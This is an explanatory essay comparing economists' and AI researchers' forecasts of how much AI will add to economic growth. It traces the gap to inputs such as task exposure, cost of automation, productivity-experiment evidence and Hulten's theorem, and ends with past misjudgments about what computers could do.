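# Economists on AI capabilities and AI researchers on economic growth

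## The dispute and what each side knows

Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how much AI will add to economic growth. Published forecasts for roughly the next decade range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to about 30 percentage points. The low figures come mostly from economists at universities, central banks and international organisations, and the high ones come mostly from people who build AI systems or track their progress. Each group's forecasts also depend on assumptions about the other's subject, because economists have to assume something about what AI will be able to do and AI researchers have to assume something about how an economy turns that ability into output.

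Growth here means the yearly percentage rise in GDP, the inflation-adjusted value of what an economy produces and sells. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of work by the economist Charles Jones, notes that electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the computer all arrived without changing that rate for long. In that record, an extra 0.1 percentage points would be very hard to detect, and an extra 30 would be unprecedented.

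### Compounding and productivity

Growth compounds, so differences between growth rates matter more than they seem to. An economy that grows at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth a year | Years to double | Size after ten years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 122 |
| 5% | 14 | 163 |
| 15% | 5 | 405 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 1,379 |

The bottom row is roughly where "explosive growth" begins. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines the term as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the combined GDP of all countries.

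Many forecasters predict productivity instead of GDP, and there are two kinds of it. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Productivity*. Nobody observes TFP directly. Statisticians take the growth of output and subtract the growth of labour and of capital, each weighted by its share in costs, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls what remains the "residual":

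$$g_{TFP} = g_{output} - s_L\, g_{labour} - s_K\, g_{capital}$$

Suppose output grows by 3 percent, hours by 1 percent and capital by 4 percent, with labour taking 60 percent of costs and capital 40. TFP growth is then 3 − 0.6 − 1.6 = 0.8 percent. Labour productivity grows by 2 percent, of which 0.8 points come from TFP and 1.2 from each worker having more equipment. If AI raised TFP growth, labour productivity and GDP growth would usually rise by more, because better technology makes new equipment worth buying.

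### The spread of forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), by the economist Tom Cunningham, compares the main forecasts. Most economists it lists expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, while most AI insiders expect between 3 and 30. The academic forecasters include Daron Acemoglu of MIT, Philippe Aghion with Simon Bunel, and Anton Korinek with two sets of co-authors. The institutions include Goldman Sachs, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a university forecasting group), the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the OECD, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the European Central Bank (ECB), which published work by Antonin Bergeaud and colleagues. The highest forecast is from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress.

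| Forecast | Extra growth a year, in points | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | TFP, United States |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 | Productivity and GDP, United States |
| IMF, 2025 | 0.2 | Productivity, Europe, over five years |
| ECB, 2025 | 0.29 | TFP, euro area |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | TFP, United States |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4–1.3 | Labour productivity, countries with high AI exposure |
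| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.68–1.3 | Productivity (TFP at the low end) |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | Labour productivity, United States |
| BIS, 2024 | 2.5 | GDP |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 | Productivity and output, United States |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 | Output, if AI automates all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 30 | Gross world product |

Each side has exceptions. Korinek is an economist, but the growth figures in his work with Suh are far above those of the rest of his profession. On the AI side, Ege Erdil, lead author of the Epoch AI model, has said that he does not expect United States growth to average 30 percent a year over the next ten years, though the model gives such rates under some reasonable settings. Other insiders' figures range from well below the model's to well above them. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*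 quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30 percent and beyond, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas on "economic doublings", which OODA Loop reads as 100 percent a year.

These numbers are much less comparable than they look in a single column. The OECD's 2024 range of 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth corresponds, in the same paper, to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth, so part of the apparent rise between the two OECD rows is only a change of measure. The BIS economists assumed 1.5 points of productivity growth and found GDP almost 30 percent higher after ten years, which gives the 2.5. They took the 1.5 partly from Goldman Sachs, so the two rows are not independent. The IMF and ECB rows likewise reuse Acemoglu's method. Goldman Sachs's decade has no fixed start date,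 because it begins once businesses have widely adopted AI. The 18 and the 30 are total growth rates, so one should subtract two or three points of ordinary growth before comparing them with the others.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek as 25-fold, but that compares Acemoglu's 0.71 percent, a total for ten years, with Korinek's 18 percent, which is for a single year. On a yearly basis the ratio is more than 200. Converting every row of the table to the same measure would change individual figures by a factor of perhaps two, but the highest figure is about 400 times the lowest, so the dispute would remain.

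### Five links from ability to GDP

Anyone who forecasts growth from AI has to make assumptions, explicitly or implicitly, about five factors: what AI can do, which tasks it takes over and at what cost, how those tasks combine into output, how fast use spreads, and how much of the result GDP records. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) makes most of these assumptions explicit. Its model calculates paths for output, wages and unemployment from the fraction of tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, the gain per task, and how far it replaces workers or assists them. Other forecasters don't estimate each factor separately. Aghion and Bunel get their upper figure by assuming that AI will raise productivity as much as electricity did in 1920s Europe, which implicitly assumes that the five factors will together have about the same effect as they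 did then.

AI researchers study capability, meaning what a system can do when someone tries it. They run the systems, watch them fail, and often see new ones before the public does. Economists also have to take a position on capability, and they disagree. According to AI Frontiers, Acemoglu separates easy tasks, where success is obvious and the steps are simple, from hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or hiring the right candidate, and he expects little from AI on the hard ones over the next decade. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuum and expects AI to keep mastering harder tasks. Both are leading economists, but much of the difference between their figures comes from a judgment about machine learning.

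AI researchers and economists each know part of what determines which tasks AI will take over. AI researchers can better judge how reliable a system will be at a task and what it will cost to run. Economists study wages, the cost of checking the system's work and how much of the job has to change around it, which determine whether a firm gains by using the system. Acemoglu multiplies small fractions together to estimate that AI will affect only 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years.

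How tasks combine into output is a question for economists. If tasks substitute easily for each other, an economy can do more of whatever has become cheap, but if they don't, the tasks that are still slow or costly become bottlenecks that limit total output. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist, so making all of it free would have a limited benefit. Economists measure how easily tasks substitute for each other with a number called the elasticity of substitution, and bottlenecks limit output severely when it is below one. They do not know this number well. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5 and report that published estimates fall on both sides of one.

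AI also has to be used before it can affect the economy. Korinek, who now heads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that there will be no economic impact "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it". AI Frontiers estimates that diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, took about 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers. Economists and historians know these cases, but AI researchers mostly do not. The past may be a poor guide, though, if AI can do some of the work of its own adoption, such as the paperwork of regulatory compliance. Whether it can is again a question about capability.

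The last step is measurement, which is the work of economists and statisticians. GDP counts sales, but it largely leaves out free digital services and improvements in quality, a problem that Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek stress in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. It also leaves out most of what people do for themselves at home. AI could therefore change daily life much more than it changes GDP. An AI researcher who imagines a transformed world and then estimates its growth rate may be including benefits that official statistics would not count.

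The chain can also feed back into itself, because if AI speeds up research, better ideas raise output, which pays for more research and more AI. This feedback makes the difference between a one-off gain and ever faster growth. Estimating it requires both kinds of knowledge: how far AI can do a researcher's job, and how research turns into productivity. Korinek and colleagues find that the feedback adds well under one percent to labour productivity by 2030 even in their most extreme scenario, though they note that their model omits some of it and probably gives a lower bound.

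### Where the gap could come from

Different assumptions about either AI or the economy can produce a large gap between forecasts. Korinek and colleagues kept their model of the economy fixed and varied its inputs, chiefly those about AI. GDP in 2030 was 1.6 percent higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the middle one and 32 percent higher in the extreme one, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and yearly growth reaches 15 percent. Even with one set of economic assumptions, the results cover a good part of the range in Cunningham's table.

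Different economic assumptions can do the same with AI held roughly constant. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, as reported by Conversable Economist, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent in total, probably over decades. In Epoch AI's model, growth reaches 30 percent *every year* once AI has automated 50 to 70 percent of tasks, according to *AI and explosive growth redux*. The two calculations treat bottlenecks differently, and Epoch AI's also lets investors put vast sums into computing, but all of their differences are about how an economy works.

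People who try to explain the dispute disagree about its main cause. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes it largely to AI researchers expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do, while most economists do not. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the main cause is that economists take bottlenecks seriously as a limit on growth. If the AGI explanation is right, the economists' weak point is their knowledge of AI. On Coey's account, the problem could just as easily be the AI researchers' economics, although he thinks the economists' growth models need updating for AI.

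### Judging outside one's field

Both groups are what Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls epistemic trespassers, people with expertise in one field who pass judgment on questions in another where they lack it. For Ballantyne, expertise requires both enough relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it, and a trespasser may lack either or both. His stock example is Linus Pauling, a great chemist who told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne worries more about a less visible case, the "hybridized" question, which nobody can answer reliably without evidence or skills from two or more fields. How AI will affect growth is such a question, so some trespassing on it is unavoidable. Ballantyne suspects that "we must trespass to answer most important questions", and recommends doing it with experts from the other field. Levy and Varley, in *Mind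 the guardrails*, are more lenient. They argue that trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have thought, provided the trespasser has a good sense of whom to defer to and when.

Ballantyne allows that experts are still working inside their own field when they say only "if the other field shows this, then that follows". In economics, this is a conditional forecast, which says what happens if AI reaches a stated level of capability. Agrawal and colleagues ran a conference on this basis in September 2025, asking economists to "suspend disbelief", assume that transformative AI exists, and work out what follows for the areas they study. But a conditional forecast gives no figure for the next ten years until somebody says how capable AI will be, and people tend to drop the condition when they repeat the forecast. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent applies to a scenario in which AI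 automates all work within twenty years, but in a column of forecasts it looks like a prediction.

It is therefore easy to show that each side lacks knowledge, but this explains less than it seems to, because ignorance can produce errors in either direction. To explain why economists give lower estimates than AI researchers, the missing knowledge has to push each group's answer in a predictable direction. It might, since an economist who knows AI mainly through last year's products will tend to underrate next year's, and an AI researcher who has never studied bottlenecks or diffusion will tend to move too quickly from what AI can do to how much the economy will grow. But the errors could also run the other way. An economist may believe a vendor's claims too readily, and an engineer who spends the day on a model's failures may underrate what firms can do with it anyway. The gap might also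 have other causes, such as the financial interests of people who work at AI companies, or a tendency for people who already expect enormous change to choose to work on AI.

Each side's missing knowledge may bias its growth forecasts in a predictable direction, and whether it does, and by how much, can be tested. If economists' forecasts are low mainly because they underrate AI, they should rise sharply when economists are told to assume very capable AI. If AI researchers' forecasts are high mainly because they neglect the economics, a large gap between the two groups should remain even when both make the same assumption about what AI can do.

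## How economists turn an assumption about AI into a growth figure

Daron Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points a year is the lowest in Cunningham's table, and several of the other low forecasts use his method with different numbers. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), first circulated as a draft in April 2024, multiplies an estimate of how much of the economy's work AI will affect by an estimate of how much AI will save on that work. Anyone who disagrees with either estimate can easily replace it and see how the forecast changes.

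### Hulten's theorem

The justification for multiplying is Hulten's theorem, a result by the economist Charles Hulten. When a task becomes slightly cheaper to do, the productivity of the whole economy rises by the percentage saved times the task's share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of GDP and its cost falls by 10 percent, TFP rises by 0.2 percent. For many tasks together:

$$\text{TFP gain} \approx \text{share of GDP affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

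When bookkeeping gets cheaper, firms will buy more of it, move staff to other work and change their prices. The formula leaves out these responses. The theorem allows this because firms in a competitive economy have already spread their spending so that the last dollar earns about the same in every use. Moving a little money from one use to another therefore hardly changes output, and only the direct saving counts. This holds only if markets work reasonably well and the improvement is small.

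### Acemoglu's inputs

Acemoglu breaks each of the product's two factors into two parts. The share of GDP affected is the share of work that AI could help with times the fraction of that work where using it would be profitable. The average cost saving is the saving on labour times labour's share of costs.

To estimate how much work AI could help with, Acemoglu starts from ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of how much of each job task a language model could do. The tasks he counts as exposed to AI account for about 20 percent of GDP, but firms won't find it worthwhile to use AI for all of them. Maja Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, where costs are relatively well documented, and estimated that US firms would profit from using AI for only 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applies that fraction to all exposed tasks, so the tasks he expects firms to use AI for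 make up 4.6 percent of GDP.

Acemoglu assumes that AI saves 27 percent on labour, which is the average from two studies. In one, customer-service workers with an AI assistant became 14 percent more productive, and in the other, professionals who used ChatGPT for short writing tasks gained 40 percent. He leaves out another well-known study, in which programmers gained 56 percent, because he considers its test task too narrow. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of a task's cost, and the rest goes to things like equipment and office space, so saving 27 percent on labour cuts the whole cost by 14.4 percent.

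The four inputs, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists them, multiply out to:

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 = 0.0066$$

After ten years TFP would be 0.66 percent higher than without AI, or about 0.07 percent a year. In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu simplified the calculation for a general audience to 4.6 percent of tasks times a 14 percent gain. That 14 percent is the saving after adjusting for labour's share, and it matches the customer-service result only by coincidence. The paper's draft used a labour share of 57 percent, which is why many people quote a total of 0.71 percent instead of 0.66.

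Acemoglu then lowers the result further. The studies behind the 27 percent covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, but he expects smaller savings on exposed tasks that are hard to learn, where the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. In the draft, this correction reduced the ten-year gain from 0.71 percent to below 0.55 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the draft, says that 0.71 points *a year* would have been "a plausible estimate, in my view".

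### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept Acemoglu's formula but reassessed the evidence for each input, and estimated 0.68 percentage points of growth a year.

Aghion and Bunel's largest change is to exposure, which they raise from Acemoglu's 20 percent to 60 percent. They found published estimates from 18.5 to 68 percent and based their central figure on an IMF study, which rates the abilities that occupations require instead of rating individual tasks. The IMF figure is a share of tasks, and they assume that the share of GDP is similar. The increase is therefore partly a change in what "exposed" means, and they could make it without thinking AI is any more capable than Acemoglu does.

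They also reject the fixed 23 percent. It reflects costs at the time of the study, so applying it to a whole decade implies that AI will not become any cheaper to use. It also describes computer vision, which may be a poor guide to generative AI. Svanberg and colleagues had calculated how the fraction would rise as costs fell. If costs fall by 22 percent a year, one estimate of how fast computing prices have recently fallen, the fraction reaches about 50 percent within ten years, which is the figure Aghion and Bunel use. If costs fall by 50 percent a year, the fraction reaches about 80 percent.

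They include the programming study and use the later results from customer service, where the gain had grown from 14 percent to about 25 percent after a few months. This gives an average labour saving of 40 percent. They keep the draft's labour share of 57 percent because they have no better estimate.

The table compares the two sets of inputs and includes the ratios that the MIT Stone Center calculates. The last column shows how Acemoglu's 0.66 percent changes when his inputs are replaced, one at a time, with Aghion and Bunel's.

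| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 1.99% |
| Fraction profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.44% |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.98% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.71% |
| All four | | | about 10 | 6.8% |

No single change gets a third of the way to 6.8 percent, but the effects of the changes multiply. In proportional terms, exposure accounts for a little under half of the tenfold gap, profitability for a third, the labour saving for about a sixth, and labour's share for almost nothing. Aghion and Bunel also ran the formula with the lowest and then the highest value they found defensible for each input, which gave a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's forecast is at the bottom of that range.

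These economists use the same model of how tasks add up to output, but their forecasts differ by a factor of ten. They disagree mostly about how much work AI can help with and what using it will cost. The profitability input also depends on wages and on how firms are organised, which economists know about, but Aghion and Bunel raised it because computing is getting cheaper. The gap between these two forecasts therefore comes much more from judgments about AI than from judgments about the economy.

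Aghion and Bunel checked their result, a gain of 0.68 points, against earlier technologies. US labour productivity growth rose from 1.4 percent a year to 2.2 percent during the digital boom of 1996 to 2007, a gain of 0.8 points, and the comparison with electricity gives 1.3 points. Their result is close to the digital figure, but this is mild support at best, because much of the disagreement is over whether AI will resemble those technologies.

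### Penn Wharton and the OECD

For the Penn Wharton forecast, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) uses Acemoglu's formula, his 23 percent and the same task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. He finds that 40 percent of GDP is exposed instead of 20 because he interprets the ratings differently. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories and, for convenience, gave a score of 0.5 to the category where AI could do 50 to 90 percent of the work. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do exactly half of the work. Acemoglu counted only tasks above one half, so he dropped the whole category. Arnon counts it at 70 percent, the middle of its range. He also counts tasks where AI could do 90 to 99 percent of the work at 95 percent, compared with Acemoglu's 75.

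Arnon's reading follows the raters' definitions, and using their scores directly as weights gives 38 percent, nearly the same as his own figure. Acemoglu's 20 percent is therefore probably too low even for the AI that Eloundou and colleagues rated. Correcting it would double Acemoglu's forecast, to about 1.3 percent over ten years.

Arnon adds a path for adoption, based on how computers, the internet and cloud services spread through workplaces. Between 40 and 50 percent of workers used each of these within its first decade. He assumes that AI saves an average of 25 percent on labour, rising to 40 percent over the coming decades. On these assumptions, AI contributes 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and a peak of about 0.2 in 2032, after which the contribution fades as firms run out of profitable new uses. TFP and GDP are 1.5 percent higher by 2035, and 3.7 percent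 higher by 2075, than they would be without AI. The US Congressional Budget Office made a similar projection in February 2026, estimating that AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, according to the think tank Third Way.

The OECD's economists get higher figures from a similar calculation. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) multiply the gain per task by exposure and by adoption for each industry, and find that AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States. According to their 2025 slides on the paper, they assume a 30 percent gain per task throughout. The low scenario combines this with 23 percent adoption, and the high one with 40 percent adoption and a broader measure of exposure. The 23 percent is the share of firms that will use AI within ten years, judging by the spread of electricity, computers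 and the internet, which is a different measure from Acemoglu's similar number.

They then combine the industries in a model that includes two effects a simple sum would miss. When one industry's services get cheaper, costs fall for the industries that buy them, which increases the overall gain. Industries that improve slowly can also take up a growing share of spending, which reduces the gain. This reduction is larger in scenarios where customers want little more of what AI makes cheap and workers and capital cannot move between industries.

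The table puts these forecasts into Acemoglu's frame. The OECD exposure figures are what its results imply if one ignores the links between industries.

| Forecast | Exposed | Of which AI is used | Saving per task | Adjusted for labour's share? | TFP gain a year, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | Yes | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton | 40% | 23%, phased in | 25%, rising | Yes | 0.15 |
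| OECD 2024, low | about 36% | 23% | 30% | No | 0.25 |
| OECD 2024, high | about 50% | 40% | 30% | No | 0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | Yes | 0.68 |

Adjusting for labour's share nearly halves the estimate. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) omits the adjustment because a worker who finishes a task sooner also frees the computer and the office sooner, so the gain applies to capital as well as labour. Applying the adjustment, as Acemoglu does, would reduce the OECD's range of 0.25 to 0.6 to about 0.13 to 0.32. Whether capital costs fall along with working time is a question of economic measurement, and knowing more about AI would do little to settle it.

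The same study extends the estimates to the other G7 countries and models faster adoption. It assumes that between 30 and about 60 percent of firms in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany will use AI in their core business by 2034. The upper figure is based on the spread of mobile phones. These assumptions produce the OECD's estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth for the United States and Britain. The estimate for Italy and Japan is 0.2 to 0.8 points, partly because finance, software and other highly exposed services are a smaller part of their economies. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that AI adds up to 0.9 points a year to US TFP growth, 50 percent more than their top figure from 2024.

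### Where Hulten's theorem stops being reliable

All of these forecasts depend on the changes being small. When changes are large, the size of an improvement depends on whether it is measured in output or time. Someone who produces 40 percent more per hour needs 29 percent less time for each unit, while at 2 percent the difference between the two measures would be negligible. In the supplemental appendix to the 2026 paper, the OECD economists review seven studies of AI at work with an average gain of 37 percent, and note that some measured time and others output. Forecasters who put such numbers directly into the formula can be off by a quarter or more.

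Hulten's theorem weights each activity by its starting share of the economy, but that share often shrinks when the activity becomes much cheaper. Filippucci and colleagues give the example of US computer and electronics manufacturing, where TFP rose by about 800 percent between 1995 and 2007 while the industry's share of value added fell from 2.2 to 1.7 percent. Multiplying 800 percent by the starting share would imply that this industry alone raised the whole economy's productivity by 17.6 percent. With logarithms, the usual way to handle large changes, the contribution is 4.8 percent using the starting share and 3.7 percent using the final one.

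For the scenarios that most economists consider, these errors are still much smaller than the disagreement over inputs, which changes the answer tenfold. MIT Stone Center compares the simple product with the full model of Korinek, Jones and colleagues, which covers the six years to 2030. In their modest scenario, the product gives a gain of 0.72 percent and the full model gives 0.7 percent. In the extreme scenario, the figures are 14.4 percent and 13.4 percent.

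The formula does have a ceiling, however. If AI affected every task in the economy, were profitable to use everywhere, and still saved Acemoglu's 27 percent on labour, TFP would rise by about 14 percent over ten years, or roughly 1.4 points a year. If AI eliminated labour costs altogether, the formula would give 53.5 percent over the decade, or 4.4 percent a year. The formula is meant for small changes and is unreliable for ones this large, but even the most optimistic assumptions about AI cannot make it produce growth of 30 percent a year. Underrating AI could explain why Acemoglu's figure is below Aghion and Bunel's, but a forecast of explosive growth also requires a different model of the economy.

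### Two choices that keep the figures low

The ceiling comes partly from treating AI as a one-time improvement. In these forecasts, the main change over the ten years is that more firms adopt AI, while its abilities stay roughly where they were when the forecasters wrote. The OECD's exposure measures describe the language models of 2023, or software built on top of them. Aghion and Bunel assume that AI becomes cheaper but doesn't take on new kinds of work, while Arnon assumes that the saving per task grows slowly. Once firms have adopted AI wherever it is profitable, the extra growth ends or nearly ends. Aghion and Bunel call the effect transitory, and Arnon projects that less than 0.04 percentage points a year will remain in the long run.

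Jones and Tonetti, economists who study the history of automation, argue that counting only a one-time saving misses most of the gain. When automation is gradual, a firm hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving faster than people do.

As a rough calculation, suppose the tasks in Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of the economy get 22 percent cheaper each year, the rate Aghion and Bunel use for computing. After ten years they cost 92 percent less. Total productivity rises by about 4 percent if the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and by about 12 percent if spending on each task stays constant. Either result is several times Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, with no increase in the number of tasks AI can do. The 22 percent rate is generous, since computing is only part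 of the cost of a task.

The other choice is to leave out research. All of these forecasts count AI's effect on producing goods and services but not its effect on producing ideas, which could raise growth permanently. Aghion and Bunel say this in their abstract and therefore regard 0.68 as a possible lower bound. They leave the effect out because they cannot quantify it. For example, AI has suggested millions of possible new materials, but somebody still has to make and test them. Arnon notes that the effect on innovation could also be negative. But Aghion and Bunel also leave out weak competition among the companies that control data and computing power, which they think could hold growth back as it did after the digital boom.

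Economists can reasonably defend these choices. A ten-year forecast should rest on measured effects, because a forecaster who assumes abilities that no system has yet shown can get almost any result. Acemoglu presents his 4.6 percent as an estimate from the available evidence, and argues that larger gains, for instance in medical diagnosis, would need much more reliable models than the ones he saw. Earlier technologies also give reason for caution. Electricity took about thirty years to show up in productivity, because factories built around a central drive shaft had to reorganise before separate electric motors were of much use. Measured effects may well be too high, since researchers tend to test AI where they expect it to help. The OECD economists give this as their reason for relying on only the three most precise estimates.

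The defence is strongest for the saving on labour, which does come from studies of people at work, and weaker for the rest. The 23 percent comes from a cost model of another kind of AI at the prices of the time. The exposure share, which changes the result more than any other input, comes from ratings of what language models could do in 2023. Holding AI's abilities constant for ten years is also a prediction about AI, and it needs as much support as a prediction that they will improve. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describing such forecasts as unavoidably joint forecasts of what AI will be able to do and how it will spread.

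## Where economists get their view of what AI can do

Three of the four inputs in Acemoglu's formula depend on what AI can do: how much work it could help with, how much of that would be worth the cost, and how much labour it would save. The first comes from ratings by a team mostly from OpenAI, the second from a study of computer vision, and the third from experiments with language models that predate GPT-4.

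### Rating tasks for exposure

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues started from O*NET, a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. For each task, they asked whether a language model could cut the time a person needs by at least half without lowering the quality. They called a task directly exposed if ChatGPT alone could do this. They counted other tasks as exposed only with extra software that developers could build around the model.

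Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They rated the clearly physical activities themselves and gave most of the rest to annotators who already reviewed model outputs for the company. An early version of GPT-4 then rated every task separately. The instructions described a model that could take in about 2,000 words, far fewer than current models can.

The human raters rated 15 percent of tasks as directly exposed, and GPT-4 rated 14 percent that way. Including tasks that would be exposed only with extra software raised the shares to 47 and 56 percent. Most of the measured exposure therefore depends on a guess about software that in many cases did not exist yet.

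The two sets of ratings also agree less than these totals suggest. On direct exposure they match for 81 percent of tasks, but two raters who each picked about 15 percent of tasks at random would match for about 75 percent. The correlation is only 0.22, though it is 0.65 for the broader question of whether a task is exposed at all, with or without extra software.

Economists who use these ratings rely on AI specialists to judge AI, which is appropriate, but the raters' knowledge of jobs was weaker. Eloundou and colleagues warn that the raters came from a narrow range of occupations and mostly did not know which job an activity belonged to.

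They also say they measured what was feasible at the time, and they make no prediction about when models will improve or when firms will use them. The forecasters added the ten-year horizon. The Penn Wharton Budget Model used the ratings to estimate exposure at 75.5 percent for office and administrative jobs and 62.6 percent for computer and mathematical jobs.

### How a figure about vision came to stand for AI

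Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote *Beyond AI Exposure* to correct a weakness in exposure ratings, which ignore the cost of building an AI system. Their example is a bakery whose five bakers spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. A vision system that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year in wages, far less than the system would cost.

They did the same comparison for 414 visual tasks across the US economy. In an online survey, workers who knew the tasks said how accurate a system would have to be. From those answers they estimated the cost of data, computing and engineering over five years, and compared it with what firms of each size pay people to do the task. They assumed an image model the size of VGG-19, a design from 2014. They also assumed that the engineering would cost $1.765 million to build a system and about $243,000 a year to maintain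 it, figures from one case study of a project that didn't involve vision.

Visual tasks account for 1.6 percent of pay in US businesses outside farming, and firms would save money by automating the tasks behind 23 percent of that pay. Acemoglu applies this 23 percent figure to all exposed tasks.

The share is low mainly because each firm has to pay the fixed costs itself. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9 percent of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. If one system could do each task for the entire economy, the share would be 88 percent. Language models are much closer to this second case, because a developer trains a model once and sells it to millions of users.

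Svanberg and colleagues noted that language models carry over between settings better than vision models do, and that firms often have plenty of text to train them on. But they expected that many firms would still need customised models, for example to handle information about their own products, and they thought the economics would be broadly similar to those of vision models.

They also calculated the share for a firm that gets data and computing for free and pays only for a small engineering team. It came to 49 percent, and this case may be the best guide to a firm that adapts an existing language model. With Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged, a share of 49 percent would raise his ten-year gain from 0.66 to 1.4 percent, and 88 percent would raise it to 2.5 percent. Both increases are large relative to his forecast, but even a 2.5 percent gain over ten years is only about 0.25 points a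 year.

More recent work does not suggest that 23 percent was too low for vision itself. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, models firms that can automate part of a task, not just all or none of it. It finds that about 11 percent of visual work would be worth automating for a single firm, and much more with systems that serve the whole economy.

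As the figure spread, it lost some of its qualifications. MIT Sloan's summary of Acemoglu's paper says that AI could profitably do "about a quarter" of exposed tasks. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* keeps the reference to vision but describes 23 percent as the share that firms could profitably automate within the next ten years, whereas the original figure was for costs at the time.

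### The models in the productivity experiments

The estimate of labour savings comes from experiments on people at work, who used AI systems that are now several generations old. The customer-service workers used an assistant built on GPT-3 that their company introduced in 2020 and 2021. The professionals in the writing study used the first version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. The programmers, whom only Aghion and Bunel include, used an early version of GitHub Copilot that ran on a descendant of GPT-3.

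In all three experiments, the AI made suggestions and a person did the job. None tested an agent, a system that carries out a whole assignment by itself.

Economists still cite this evidence. Acemoglu (2026) cites the same three experiments in *Not All Is Well with AI*, his slides for a World Bank talk in May 2026, as evidence that AI can raise productivity. He also cites an experiment on consultants who used GPT-4, and adds that the overall results are mixed.

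Some delay is unavoidable because a careful experiment takes a year or more to run and publish. Newer models do not always produce larger gains. In a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19 percent longer with AI than without it.

### Earlier judgments about what computers could not do

Economists have misjudged the limits of computers before. In a 2003 paper that shaped much of the later research on automation, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane called a task routine if a programmer could write it out as explicit rules. They argued that computers replace people at routine tasks, help them with work that requires judgment or persuasion, and have little effect on nonroutine physical work such as driving a truck. Their examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading handwriting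 on a cheque. In their 2004 book, *The New Division of Labor*, Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering a set of rules that could reproduce what a driver does when turning left across oncoming traffic.

The cheque example was already out of date. In 1998 the computer scientist Yann LeCun and colleagues had reported that their neural network was reading several million cheques a day. Driving took longer to automate. In a 142-mile desert race for driverless vehicles in 2004, no entrant got further than about 7 miles, but five finished the next year's race. Google announced in 2010 that its cars had driven 140,000 miles with people supervising. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by late 2025 it was selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week.

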